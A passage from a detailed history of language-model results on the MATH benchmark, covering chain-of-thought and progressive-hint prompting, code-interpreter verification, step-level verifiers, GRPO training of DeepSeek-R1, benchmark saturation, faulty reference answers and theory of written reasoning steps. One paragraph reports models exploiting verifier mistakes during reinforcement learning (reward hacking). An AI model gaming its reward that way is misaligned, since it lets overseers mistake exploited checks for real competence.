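GPT-4 almost certainly wrote a chain of thought for both the 42.2% and the 50.4% scores, so adding one is unlikely to explain the rise. *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the 50.4% and compares it with an earlier score of 42.5%, which it also labels as chain of thought. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the 42.5% the same label. Zhou and colleagues' baseline of 42.2% is very close to that figure and probably has the same origin.

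The main known difference between how the two scores were obtained is the worked examples in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues used a method from *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022), which picks as examples the problems whose solutions have the most steps. On GSM8K, these examples averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for hand-written ones. They raised the GSM8K accuracy of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before GPT-4, from 56.1% to 67.0%, but the same model's score fell from 81.0% to 77.4% on SVAMP, a set of easier word problems.

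None of these scores is for direct answers, so they do not show how much GPT-4 gained on MATH from writing out steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's training data also included training problems from MATH and GSM8K, which Google had not used for Minerva's main results.

Zheng and colleagues' own contribution was progressive-hint prompting, which puts the same question to the model several times:

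1. Get a first answer with a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Ask again, with a hint after the question that the answer is near the one the model has just given.
3. Repeat, adding each new answer to the hint, until two answers in a row are the same.

Some of the worked examples in the prompt contain a correct hint and others a wrong one, so the model sees solutions that confirm the hint and solutions that depart from it. GPT-4 averaged 2.8 rounds per problem, with a minimum of two, and gained 3.5 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT at the time, averaged 3.7 rounds and improved from 34.1% to 36.5%. These are modest gains for roughly three times the text. One reason may be that the rounds are not independent. In majority voting, a model that repeats an answer does so without seeing its earlier attempt, whereas here it sees the earlier answer.

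### Running code

Code Interpreter was a version of GPT-4 in ChatGPT that could write Python, run it, read the output and continue. Zhou and colleagues call it GPT4-Code. It scored 69.7% on MATH without worked examples, 27.5 points above their GPT-4 baseline.

To find out how much of this came from the code, they gave GPT4-Code three prompts. The first prohibited code, the second allowed a single block of it, and the third set no restriction. One problem asks for the sum of the digits in the decimal form of 4321/(5⁷ · 2⁸), and the model answered it differently each time:

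- **No code.** The model took the denominator to be 10⁷, which loses a factor of 2, and answered 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10.
- **One block.** It began by factorising 4321 incorrectly in words. Python then evaluated the wrong fraction accurately, and the digits added up to 18.
- **No restriction.** It used a first piece of code to rewrite the denominator as 2 · 10⁷ and a second to get 0.00021605, whose digits add up to 14. This is correct.

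Over the whole benchmark, accuracy was 6.9 points higher when one block of code was allowed than when code was prohibited. Gou and colleagues report a similar effect for the ordinary GPT-4, which scored 51.8% when it translated each problem into one program and 42.5% when it reasoned in words. A single program therefore added about 7 to 9 points. The rest of the 27.5-point gap must come from running code repeatedly and from other differences between GPT4-Code and the GPT-4 that produced the baseline. Zhou and colleagues mainly credit the repeated use of code, but their comparison cannot confirm this because the company that made both models had not published how they differed.

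Running code more than once can help the model detect its mistakes. Asked to solve 3²ˣ + 19 = 10ˣ, GPT4-Code limited to one block of code started a numerical search at x = 1 and returned the wrong answer, 1.00. Without that limit, its first search returned x = 0. It substituted 0 into the equation, got 20 on one side and 1 on the other, and searched again from a different starting point, this time finding the correct answer, 2. In another problem, it calculated that a man would wait −311 minutes for a bus. It then wrote that a waiting time cannot be negative and, after two more failed attempts, reached the correct answer of 18 minutes.

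Written reasoning still helped when a model could run programs. Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 solve training problems from MATH and GSM8K in a mixture of sentences and code, kept about 16,000 solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned Meta's open models on them. They then added solutions the fine-tuned models had produced to the training data. The 34-billion-parameter version scored 50.8% on MATH, the first open model above 50%. The best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, had scored 22.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.6%, while a variant that wrote only programs scored 36.8%.

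### Checking the answer

GPT4-Code often corrected code that failed or gave an absurd result, but it could miss a wrong answer that looked plausible. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to verify its answer with the code interpreter. Each check ends as True, False or Uncertain. The model gives its answer if the check is True, and is supposed to revise the solution and check again if it is False. Uncertain means that the model found no good way to check, and the answer stands.

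One problem is to find the sum of all positive integers r for which the least common multiple of r and 700 is 7000. In one attempt, the model found r = 1000 and r = 7000, used Python to compute both least common multiples, got 7000 each time and correctly answered 8000. In another, it proposed 1, 2, 5 and 10. These failed the check, but the revised answer was also wrong. Testing each value of r on a list also cannot reveal that a value is missing from it.

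Verification in code raised accuracy from 69.7% to 73.5%, with gains in all seven subjects. Prompting for verification in words instead gave 69.3%, with lower scores in four subjects. The drop of 0.4 points is far too small to show that checking in words does harm, but there is no sign that it helps. A likely reason is that a model rereading its own argument tends to repeat its original error, whereas a program recalculates the result.

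A program can repeat an error too, if the model builds it into the check. In one solution, the model had to find the angle ABC for the points A = (1, −11, 2), B = (3, −4, 1) and C = (−2, 1, −1). The vectors from B to A and from B to C have a dot product of −27, and the model correctly calculated an angle of 120°. It then "verified" this by multiplying the two lengths by the cosine of 120°, which gave −27 again. This check only runs the same formula backwards, so it would also have passed if the model had reversed one of the vectors by mistake and got a dot product of 27 and an angle of 60°.

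Despite such cases, a result of True was usually reliable. On average, about 96% of the answers that passed the check were correct.

### A weighted vote

Zhou and colleagues used this reliability to improve majority voting, which counts every solution equally. In their version, solution i has a final answer aᵢ and a verification state vᵢ, and each of the three states has a weight. The score of a candidate answer a is

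Score(a) = Σᵥ wᵥ · #{i : aᵢ = a and vᵢ = v},

where v runs over True, Uncertain and False, and # counts the solutions that meet the condition. The answer with the highest score wins. If all three weights are equal, this is ordinary majority voting. Normally True has the largest weight and False the smallest.

The angle problem shows how the weights can change the outcome. Zhou and colleagues print three solutions to it:

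| Solution | Answer | State | Illustrative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120° | True | 1 |
| Second | 60° | Uncertain | 0.5 |
| Third | 60° | False | 0.2 |

An ordinary vote picks 60° by two to one. With the weights shown, the correct answer, 120°, wins with a score of 1 against 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for 60°. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, 60° would have won with a score of 1.1. The third solution's check failed, but the model treated this as an error in the check and kept 60°.

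With 16 solutions per problem, weighted voting raised accuracy from 73.5% to 84.3%. Voting with equal weights would have produced some of this gain. Zhou and colleagues found that weighted voting was more accurate than equal-weight voting for every number of solutions they tried, as long as True counted for more than Uncertain, and Uncertain for at least as much as False. When they gave False twice the weight of the other two states, weighted voting was less accurate than equal-weight voting.

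### A verifier for every step

Three months earlier, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had reached 78.2% on a sample of MATH without running any code. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution separately, a method they call process supervision. Under outcome supervision, which Cobbe and colleagues used in their work on GSM8K, a verifier learns only from whether the final answer is right.

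The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human feedback to act as a chatbot. Lightman and colleagues trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and taught it to put each step on its own line. People then labelled the steps as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral (misleading or unhelpful, but not strictly false). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

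Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best verifier so far. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them would teach it more than labelling obvious mistakes. They retrained the verifier several times as labels came in. In a later experiment with small models, they estimated that favouring these solutions made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones. Repeated retraining brought no benefit in that experiment and was unstable for reasons they could not identify.

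The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A ten-step solution with 0.97 for every step scores about 0.74. One with 0.99 for nine steps and 0.4 for the tenth scores about 0.37, so a single doubtful step can give an otherwise convincing solution a low score. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, as twenty steps at 0.97 would score about 0.54.

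For each of the 500 test problems, the model generated 1,860 solutions, and Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among them:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Verifier trained on steps | 78.2% |

The step-level verifier beat the outcome-level one by 5.8 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 5 points for the difference between two separate scores on 500 problems. Its lead also grew as the number of solutions increased. The 2.8-point difference between the outcome-level verifier and plain voting could easily be due to chance.

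This comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The outcome-level verifier trained on about ten times as many, chosen at random, while the step-level verifier trained on the convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with much smaller models, using their large verifier in place of human labellers. They trained small verifiers on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels gave the best results for every amount of data. When each solution had only one label, labels from the large verifier worked better than labels from final-answer checking, probably because final-answer checking marks a solution correct even if it reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.

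In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems and found little difference in accuracy. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels, any of which could explain the different result.

They also tried their verifiers on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The step-level verifier chose the right answer for 72.9%, the outcome-level one for 63.8% and voting for 61.3%. On the 84 questions from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, voting was right on 32.8% and the step-level verifier on 53.2%. On many of these questions, as with Minerva on MATH, the model evidently produced correct solutions but gave a wrong answer more often.

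Human labels for steps are expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to do without them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) says it uses an automatic method because expert labelling is hard to scale up, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how such methods typically work. A model continues a partial solution many times, and the share of continuations that end in the right answer becomes the label for the last step. If 6 out of 8 continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. This avoids the expense of human labelling, but the label is only a proxy for whether the step is correct, because a model can recover from a wrong step or, if the rest of the problem is hard, fail after a correct one.

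### Where the 500-problem sample came from

MATH-500 is a by-product of this work. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training data to give their verifier more varied problems to learn from. With MATH's 7,500 training problems, these make up the 12,000 problems in PRM800K, which left 500 for testing. Because the labels are public, other researchers can train on them too, but only those 500 MATH problems are a fair test of a model trained on the full collection.

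Other researchers adopted the sample within months. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) used a 500-problem subset under Lightman and colleagues' protocol to repeat two of the GPT-4 measurements. GPT-4 scored 48.8% with the longer worked examples, compared with 50.4% on the full test, and 53.8% with progressive hints, compared with 53.9%. Both differences are within the sample's margin of error of about 4 points, so the 500 problems were about as hard for GPT-4 as the full set.

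### The claim that chain-of-thought prompting took GPT-4 past 80%

Some later accounts credit the 2023 gains to chain-of-thought prompting alone. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write that GPT-4 achieves over 80% on MATH with chain-of-thought prompting, while earlier GPT-3 models "hovered around 40–50%". Their only reference for this is Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 paper, which appeared two years before GPT-4. The scores from the time are much lower:

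| Model | Year of score | Prompt | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2021 | eight examples with direct answers | 5.2% |
| davinci-002 | 2022 | worked examples | 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | long worked examples | 34.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | worked examples | 42.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | long worked examples | 50.4% |

In 2023, GPT-4 scored above 80% on MATH only when it used a code interpreter, checked its answers in code and generated 16 solutions per problem. Even with 1,860 chains of thought per problem and a step-level verifier, it scored just under 80%.

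The claim is more accurate for later models. *MDToC* (2025) reports chain-of-thought scores on MATH of 48.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 73.3% for GPT-4-Turbo and 81.6% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The two figures roughly fit if "GPT-4" means GPT-4o and "GPT-3" means GPT-3.5-Turbo. The lower figure could also be a GSM8K score mistaken for a MATH score, since chain-of-thought prompts gave the largest GPT-3 models between 40% and 49% on GSM8K.

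A chain-of-thought prompt barely changed GPT-4o's score, which was 81.5% without the prompt and 81.6% with it. GPT-4-Turbo gained 0.7 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo 2.9. Chat models of this generation usually wrote out their working without being asked, so these small differences measure the benefit of asking for steps and are only weak evidence about the benefit of the steps themselves.

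## Models trained to reason and the saturation of MATH, 2024 to January 2026

By 2024, asking models to show their steps no longer raised their accuracy much, and the next large gain came from training them to write longer and better chains of thought. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH with one solution per problem, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o. An early version, o1-preview, scored 85.5%.

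The 34-point lead over GPT-4o is probably overstated. According to OpenAI's *simple evals*, a public collection of test programs, the company tests models from o1 onwards on MATH-500 instead of the full test, so the two scores may come from different sets of problems. Other testers put GPT-4o at about 75% on 500 problems, which would make the lead closer to 20 points.

The gap was wider on the 2024 AIME, a contest whose earlier editions supplied some of MATH's hardest problems. GPT-4o got 9.3% right with one solution per problem and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64, while o1 got 74.4% and 83.3%. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 solutions per problem from o1 and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, accuracy rose to 93%.

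OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each problem. It did not publish the training procedure, and it showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes in detail how to train a comparable model. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. DeepSeek first applied it to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

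R1-Zero had no human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. Its prompt only told it to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each inside a pair of tags. Every training step then went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions.
2. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second reward, with equal weight, went to solutions that kept to the format.
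3. The training program compared each solution's reward with the average for the same question. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. It adjusted the model's parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If a group of G solutions earns the rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

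where std is the standard deviation. Suppose there are four solutions, only the first is right, and the format reward is the same for all of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The right solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other outcomes give:

| Right solutions out of four | Advantage of a right solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
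|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore has more influence than one of many successes on an easy problem. If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal about which to prefer. The method needs problems the model can already solve some of the time, so it depends on what the model learned earlier. DeepSeek notes that V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, enough to produce plausible candidate solutions.

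The update itself has two brakes. Let ρᵢ be the probability of solution i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training increases the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a correct solution that has become 50% more probable is treated as only 20% more probable, so raising its probability further in the same update gains nothing. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave D a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

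This algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial solution. Training the second model takes a lot of computation, and DeepSeek argues that its predictions work poorly for long chains of thought because later steps may reverse earlier ones.

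DeepSeek also chose not to use a trained verifier to reward reasoning tasks, whether it judged steps or final answers. In the company's experience, models learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes during large-scale reinforcement learning, which is known as reward hacking. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a mild form of this in 2021 with their GSM8K verifier. A program that compares answers is harder to exploit, but it restricts training to problems with a checkable answer. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions included no proofs.

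An answer check also rewards a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested for this on 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through unsound steps. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 12 of the 25 from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. The questions were chosen to provoke this fault, so the rates should be much lower on ordinary problems.

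### What changed during training

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. On MATH, accuracy improved most on the harder problems. It soon reached 90% to 95% at levels 1 to 3 and stayed there, while it rose from about 78% to 95% at level 4 and from about 55% to 90% at level 5.

The model's solutions also grew steadily longer, to thousands of tokens, although training did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one problem, an intermediate version had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the first squaring.

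Two details weaken DeepSeek's claim that the model developed this reasoning by itself. First, the company doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The word "wait" also became common only after about step 8,000, so some of the apparent breakthrough may come from the higher limit. Second, V3-Base's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it could have picked up similar habits from them.

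R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand edited chains of thought. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. After that, it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the 800,000 examples were mathematics, and these averaged about 6,000 tokens each.

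All this made little difference to mathematical accuracy. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 79.8% on AIME, against 95.9% and 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base, scored 90.2% and 39.2%. Training to reason therefore eliminated about 70% of V3's errors on MATH-500 and doubled its score on AIME.

DeepSeek found that worked examples in the prompt, which had helped large models so much in 2022, consistently made R1 worse. It recommends stating only the problem and the output format.

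Reinforcement learning did not help every model this much. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. Many of these started from distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and their reported gains were mostly within the variation between repeated runs. Reinforcement learning helped more when a model had not already learned from a reasoning model's solutions.

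### MATH-500 under one protocol

Developers choose their own test conditions, so scores from a single outside tester give a better picture of progress. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a ranking of 60 entries by a company that tests models, used one prompt and one grader for all of them. These are some of its results:

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Problems wrong out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 75.2% | 124 |
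| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 80.4% | 98 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 90.4% | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 92.2% | 39 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96.0% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 96.4% | 18 |

The largest drop in errors came with the first reasoning models. After that, each new leader could improve by only a few problems. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by two problems, far less than the margin of error of about ±1.6 points on each score. GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 94.2%, within 11 problems of Gemini 3 Pro, at about a fortieth of its price for output. With a small, cheap model this close to the leader, the test can no longer rank the best models. Vals AI archived the benchmark as saturated and stopped running it on new releases. Its final table is dated 9 January 2026.

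The best model of 2021, GPT-2 fine-tuned on MATH, got 93.1% of the benchmark wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro got 3.6% wrong, but the tests differed. GPT-2 answered all 5,000 test problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues' original program graded its answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 500 problems without fine-tuning on MATH, and Vals AI used the more tolerant grader from PRM800K. The improvement is very large, but because of these differences, the ratio of the two error rates, about 26, is not an exact measure of it.

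Some of the remaining errors in Vals AI's results are ordinary slips. One model had to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It correctly rewrote the sum as 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80° and evaluated the three squares as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to 9, but the model wrote 8 and answered 11 instead of 12.

### Why one model gets different scores

Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, from another testing company, gives GPT-5 a score of 99.4%, which leaves 3 wrong answers instead of Vals AI's 20. The same kind of gap appears for other models:

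| Model | Vals AI | Other score | Source of other score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.4% | 90.2% | DeepSeek | 9.8 points |
| o1 | 90.4% | 96.4% | OpenAI, quoted by DeepSeek | 6.0 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.2% | 97.3% | DeepSeek | 5.1 points |
| o3 | 94.6% | 99.2% | Artificial Analysis | 4.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 99.4% | Artificial Analysis | 3.4 points |

All five of Vals AI's scores are lower. Chance would push some up and others down, so the protocol is the likelier cause, although GPT-4o scored almost the same in Vals AI's test as in DeepSeek's (75.2% and 74.6%, for slightly different versions). Even the smallest gap in the table is larger than the difference between GPT-5's and o3's scores from either tester.

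Several features of Vals AI's protocol could lower a reasoning model's score. Vals AI asked for a clear and concise answer and included a worked integral as an example in the prompt, although DeepSeek advises against giving R1 examples. Vals AI also set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0 wherever it could, so that the model always took the most probable token. DeepSeek found that this setting makes models with long outputs repeat themselves, so for its own MATH-500 scores it used a temperature of 0.6 and averaged accuracy over 16 solutions per problem.

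Accuracy also depends on how much a model reasons. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5 at its "high" setting, which makes it reason for longer. Vals AI's table has two entries for Grok 3 Mini Reasoning, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI. One scored 94.2% and took 22.8 seconds per response, and the other scored 70.2% and took 9.9 seconds. Both have the same name and price, so they probably differ in how long the model was allowed to reason. A limit on output tokens can also lower a score, because a model that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit. On one problem, R1 wrote more than 26,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

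The graders and problems may also differ. Vals AI says it sampled its 500 test problems from MATH, and these may not be the 500 that Lightman and colleagues used. The published scores do not show how much each difference contributes.

Hochlehnert and colleagues varied such settings one at a time, on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8. Running the same model on five computing clusters produced gaps of up to 8 points on AIME. Accuracy shifted most on the AIME and AMC sets, which have only 30 and 40 problems, and less on MATH-500. Yet in the developers' evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues compared, the token limit ranged from about 3,000 to 32,768 and the number of solutions per problem from 1 to 64.

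### Wrong reference answers and the ceiling

A perfect solver can score below 100% if some reference answers are wrong. If a fraction e of them are wrong, the highest possible score is 1 − e, unless a solver happens to give the same wrong answers. With errors in 2% of the answers, the ceiling on a 500-problem test would be 98%, or 490 problems.

GSM8K has roughly the same error rate. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 of its test problems for cases where o3 disagreed with the reference answer, and found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions. The true numbers could be higher, because this method misses any error that o3 shares. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen popular benchmarks to remove such faults. They found that label errors had hidden real failures, and that leading models still got some elementary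 word problems wrong on the cleaned sets.

*ASyMOB* (2025) cites estimates of up to 5% to 10% for labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematical benchmarks. In one of its examples, from the olympiad problem set OlympiadBench, log₂x − 2 log₂y = 2, and the written solution correctly gives y = ½√x. But the stored answer has a stray comma between ½ and √x, so a program that compares answers literally will reject the correct one.

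The most detailed audit is of *Omni-MATH*, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems that its creators built because o1's score of 94.8% had shown MATH to be too easy. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician read every problem twice. They edited 647 entries and tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for automatic answer checking, for reasons such as a missing figure or a request for a proof. On 28 of the 61 problems that had originally come with an image, GPT-5 replied that it could not solve the problem without more information. One automatic grader marked all 28 replies wrong, and the other marked 27 wrong.

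Ballon and colleagues then had two language models grade five leading models on the 4,181 remaining problems. The graders were Omni-Judge, which came with the benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They ranked the five models differently, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini was the grader. The graders disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did.

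Two mathematicians examined 100 of the graders' 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers. In 14 cases the problem itself was flawed, and in 11 of these the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. One such problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, since 9 · 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, all pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been told to trust the reference.

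In the other 86 disagreements, Omni-Judge was almost always wrong, usually because it did not recognize that two expressions were equal. In one case GPT-5 had simplified the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), for i from 1 to n, to n(n + 1)/3 rounded up. The mathematicians used several language models to help confirm that the two are equal. A grader that is weaker than the model it grades will reject some correct answers, which further lowers the highest score the model can get.

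The ceiling on MATH-500 scores seems to be high. If Artificial Analysis marked only 3 of GPT-5's answers wrong, few of the reference answers can be faulty, unless the model had memorised the faulty ones or a lenient grader accepted answers that didn't match them. Most of the 20 errors that Vals AI counted for GPT-5 therefore probably came from the test conditions or real mistakes by the model, not from faulty references.

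### What replaced MATH

OpenAI wrote in the o1 announcement that MATH and GSM8K no longer separated the best models, and it used AIME as its main mathematics test instead. For a time Epoch AI kept MATH useful by running only the level 5 problems, which models had not yet saturated. AIME has new problems every year, but models soon saturated it too. According to Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 99.0% on the 30 problems from 2025. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis later dropped that test from its overall index, along with two other saturated benchmarks.

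Harder problems are also harder to write without mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out on 12 June 2026 with 338 problems. Contributors to the Leipzig benchmark also corrected four of its answers during its later evaluation rounds, three of them to the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

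By late 2026 the leading tests included problems that nobody had solved. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists one such test, FrontierMath Erdős, which was announced on 1 September 2026. It consists of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open that August. Within a fixed budget, a model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the test needs no reference answers.

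## What writing out the steps contributes

Almost every MATH score since 2022 comes from a model that wrote out its steps, so these scores do not show how well the same model would have done without them. Theorists have studied which calculations a model cannot complete before it starts to write, and other researchers have measured accuracy with and without steps. The measured benefit depends heavily on how researchers stop the model from writing out its steps. For one leading model in 2026, the benefit was 2.7 percentage points under one method and 16.0 under another.

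### Layers and written steps

Nearly all the models in this history are transformers, which choose each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. A layer can process all of the text at once, but it needs the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token. A longer prompt allows more work in parallel but adds no layers. However, each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the next pass can use it from the first layer.

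Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied solutions in which each line carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. For (7 + 5) ÷ (6 − 2 × (4 − 3)), such a solution reads:

1. 12 ÷ (6 − 2 × (4 − 3))
2. 12 ÷ (6 − 2 × 1)
3. 12 ÷ (6 − 2)
4. 12 ÷ 4
5. 3

Each line takes one small calculation and some copying. To answer directly, the model has to do all five calculations before it writes anything. It can work out 7 + 5 and 4 − 3 at the same time, but then it has to double the second result, subtract and divide in that order, because each step needs the result of the one before. A model with dozens of layers may well have room for these four rounds, but an expression with hundreds of nested brackets could need many more. Parallel methods can reduce the number of rounds, but under a standard assumption they cannot keep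 it constant as expressions get longer.

### What a model can compute with and without steps

Feng and colleagues proved this argument formally. For a transformer with any fixed number of layers, even if its width grows polynomially with the expression's length, there is a length at which no choice of parameters gives the right direct answer to every expression. The same is true of systems of linear equations. But a transformer of fixed size that writes out its steps can solve both tasks at any length. Five layers are enough for expressions, and four for equations if the model eliminates one variable at a time.

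The proof compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. One pass through a transformer can do no more than a circuit of constant depth in the class TC⁰. Evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The theorem assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most theorists believe, and that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. To keep the notation simple, Feng and colleagues calculate with remainders modulo a prime, so that every number fits in one token.

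Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps it may write. For an input of n tokens, they found:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, but not whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
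| About n | Also any process that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the input |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Behind most of the table is a comparison with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t operations, and CoT(t) those that some transformer can solve with t written steps. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

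TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

The left side means that one written step can do at least the work of one operation, and the right side limits how much more it can do. The proof of the left side assumes a slightly idealised transformer, for example one whose attention gives equal weight to a set of earlier tokens and none to the rest. A polynomial number of steps can also be impractical. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, n² steps would be a million tokens, about 15 times the maximum DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero to write.

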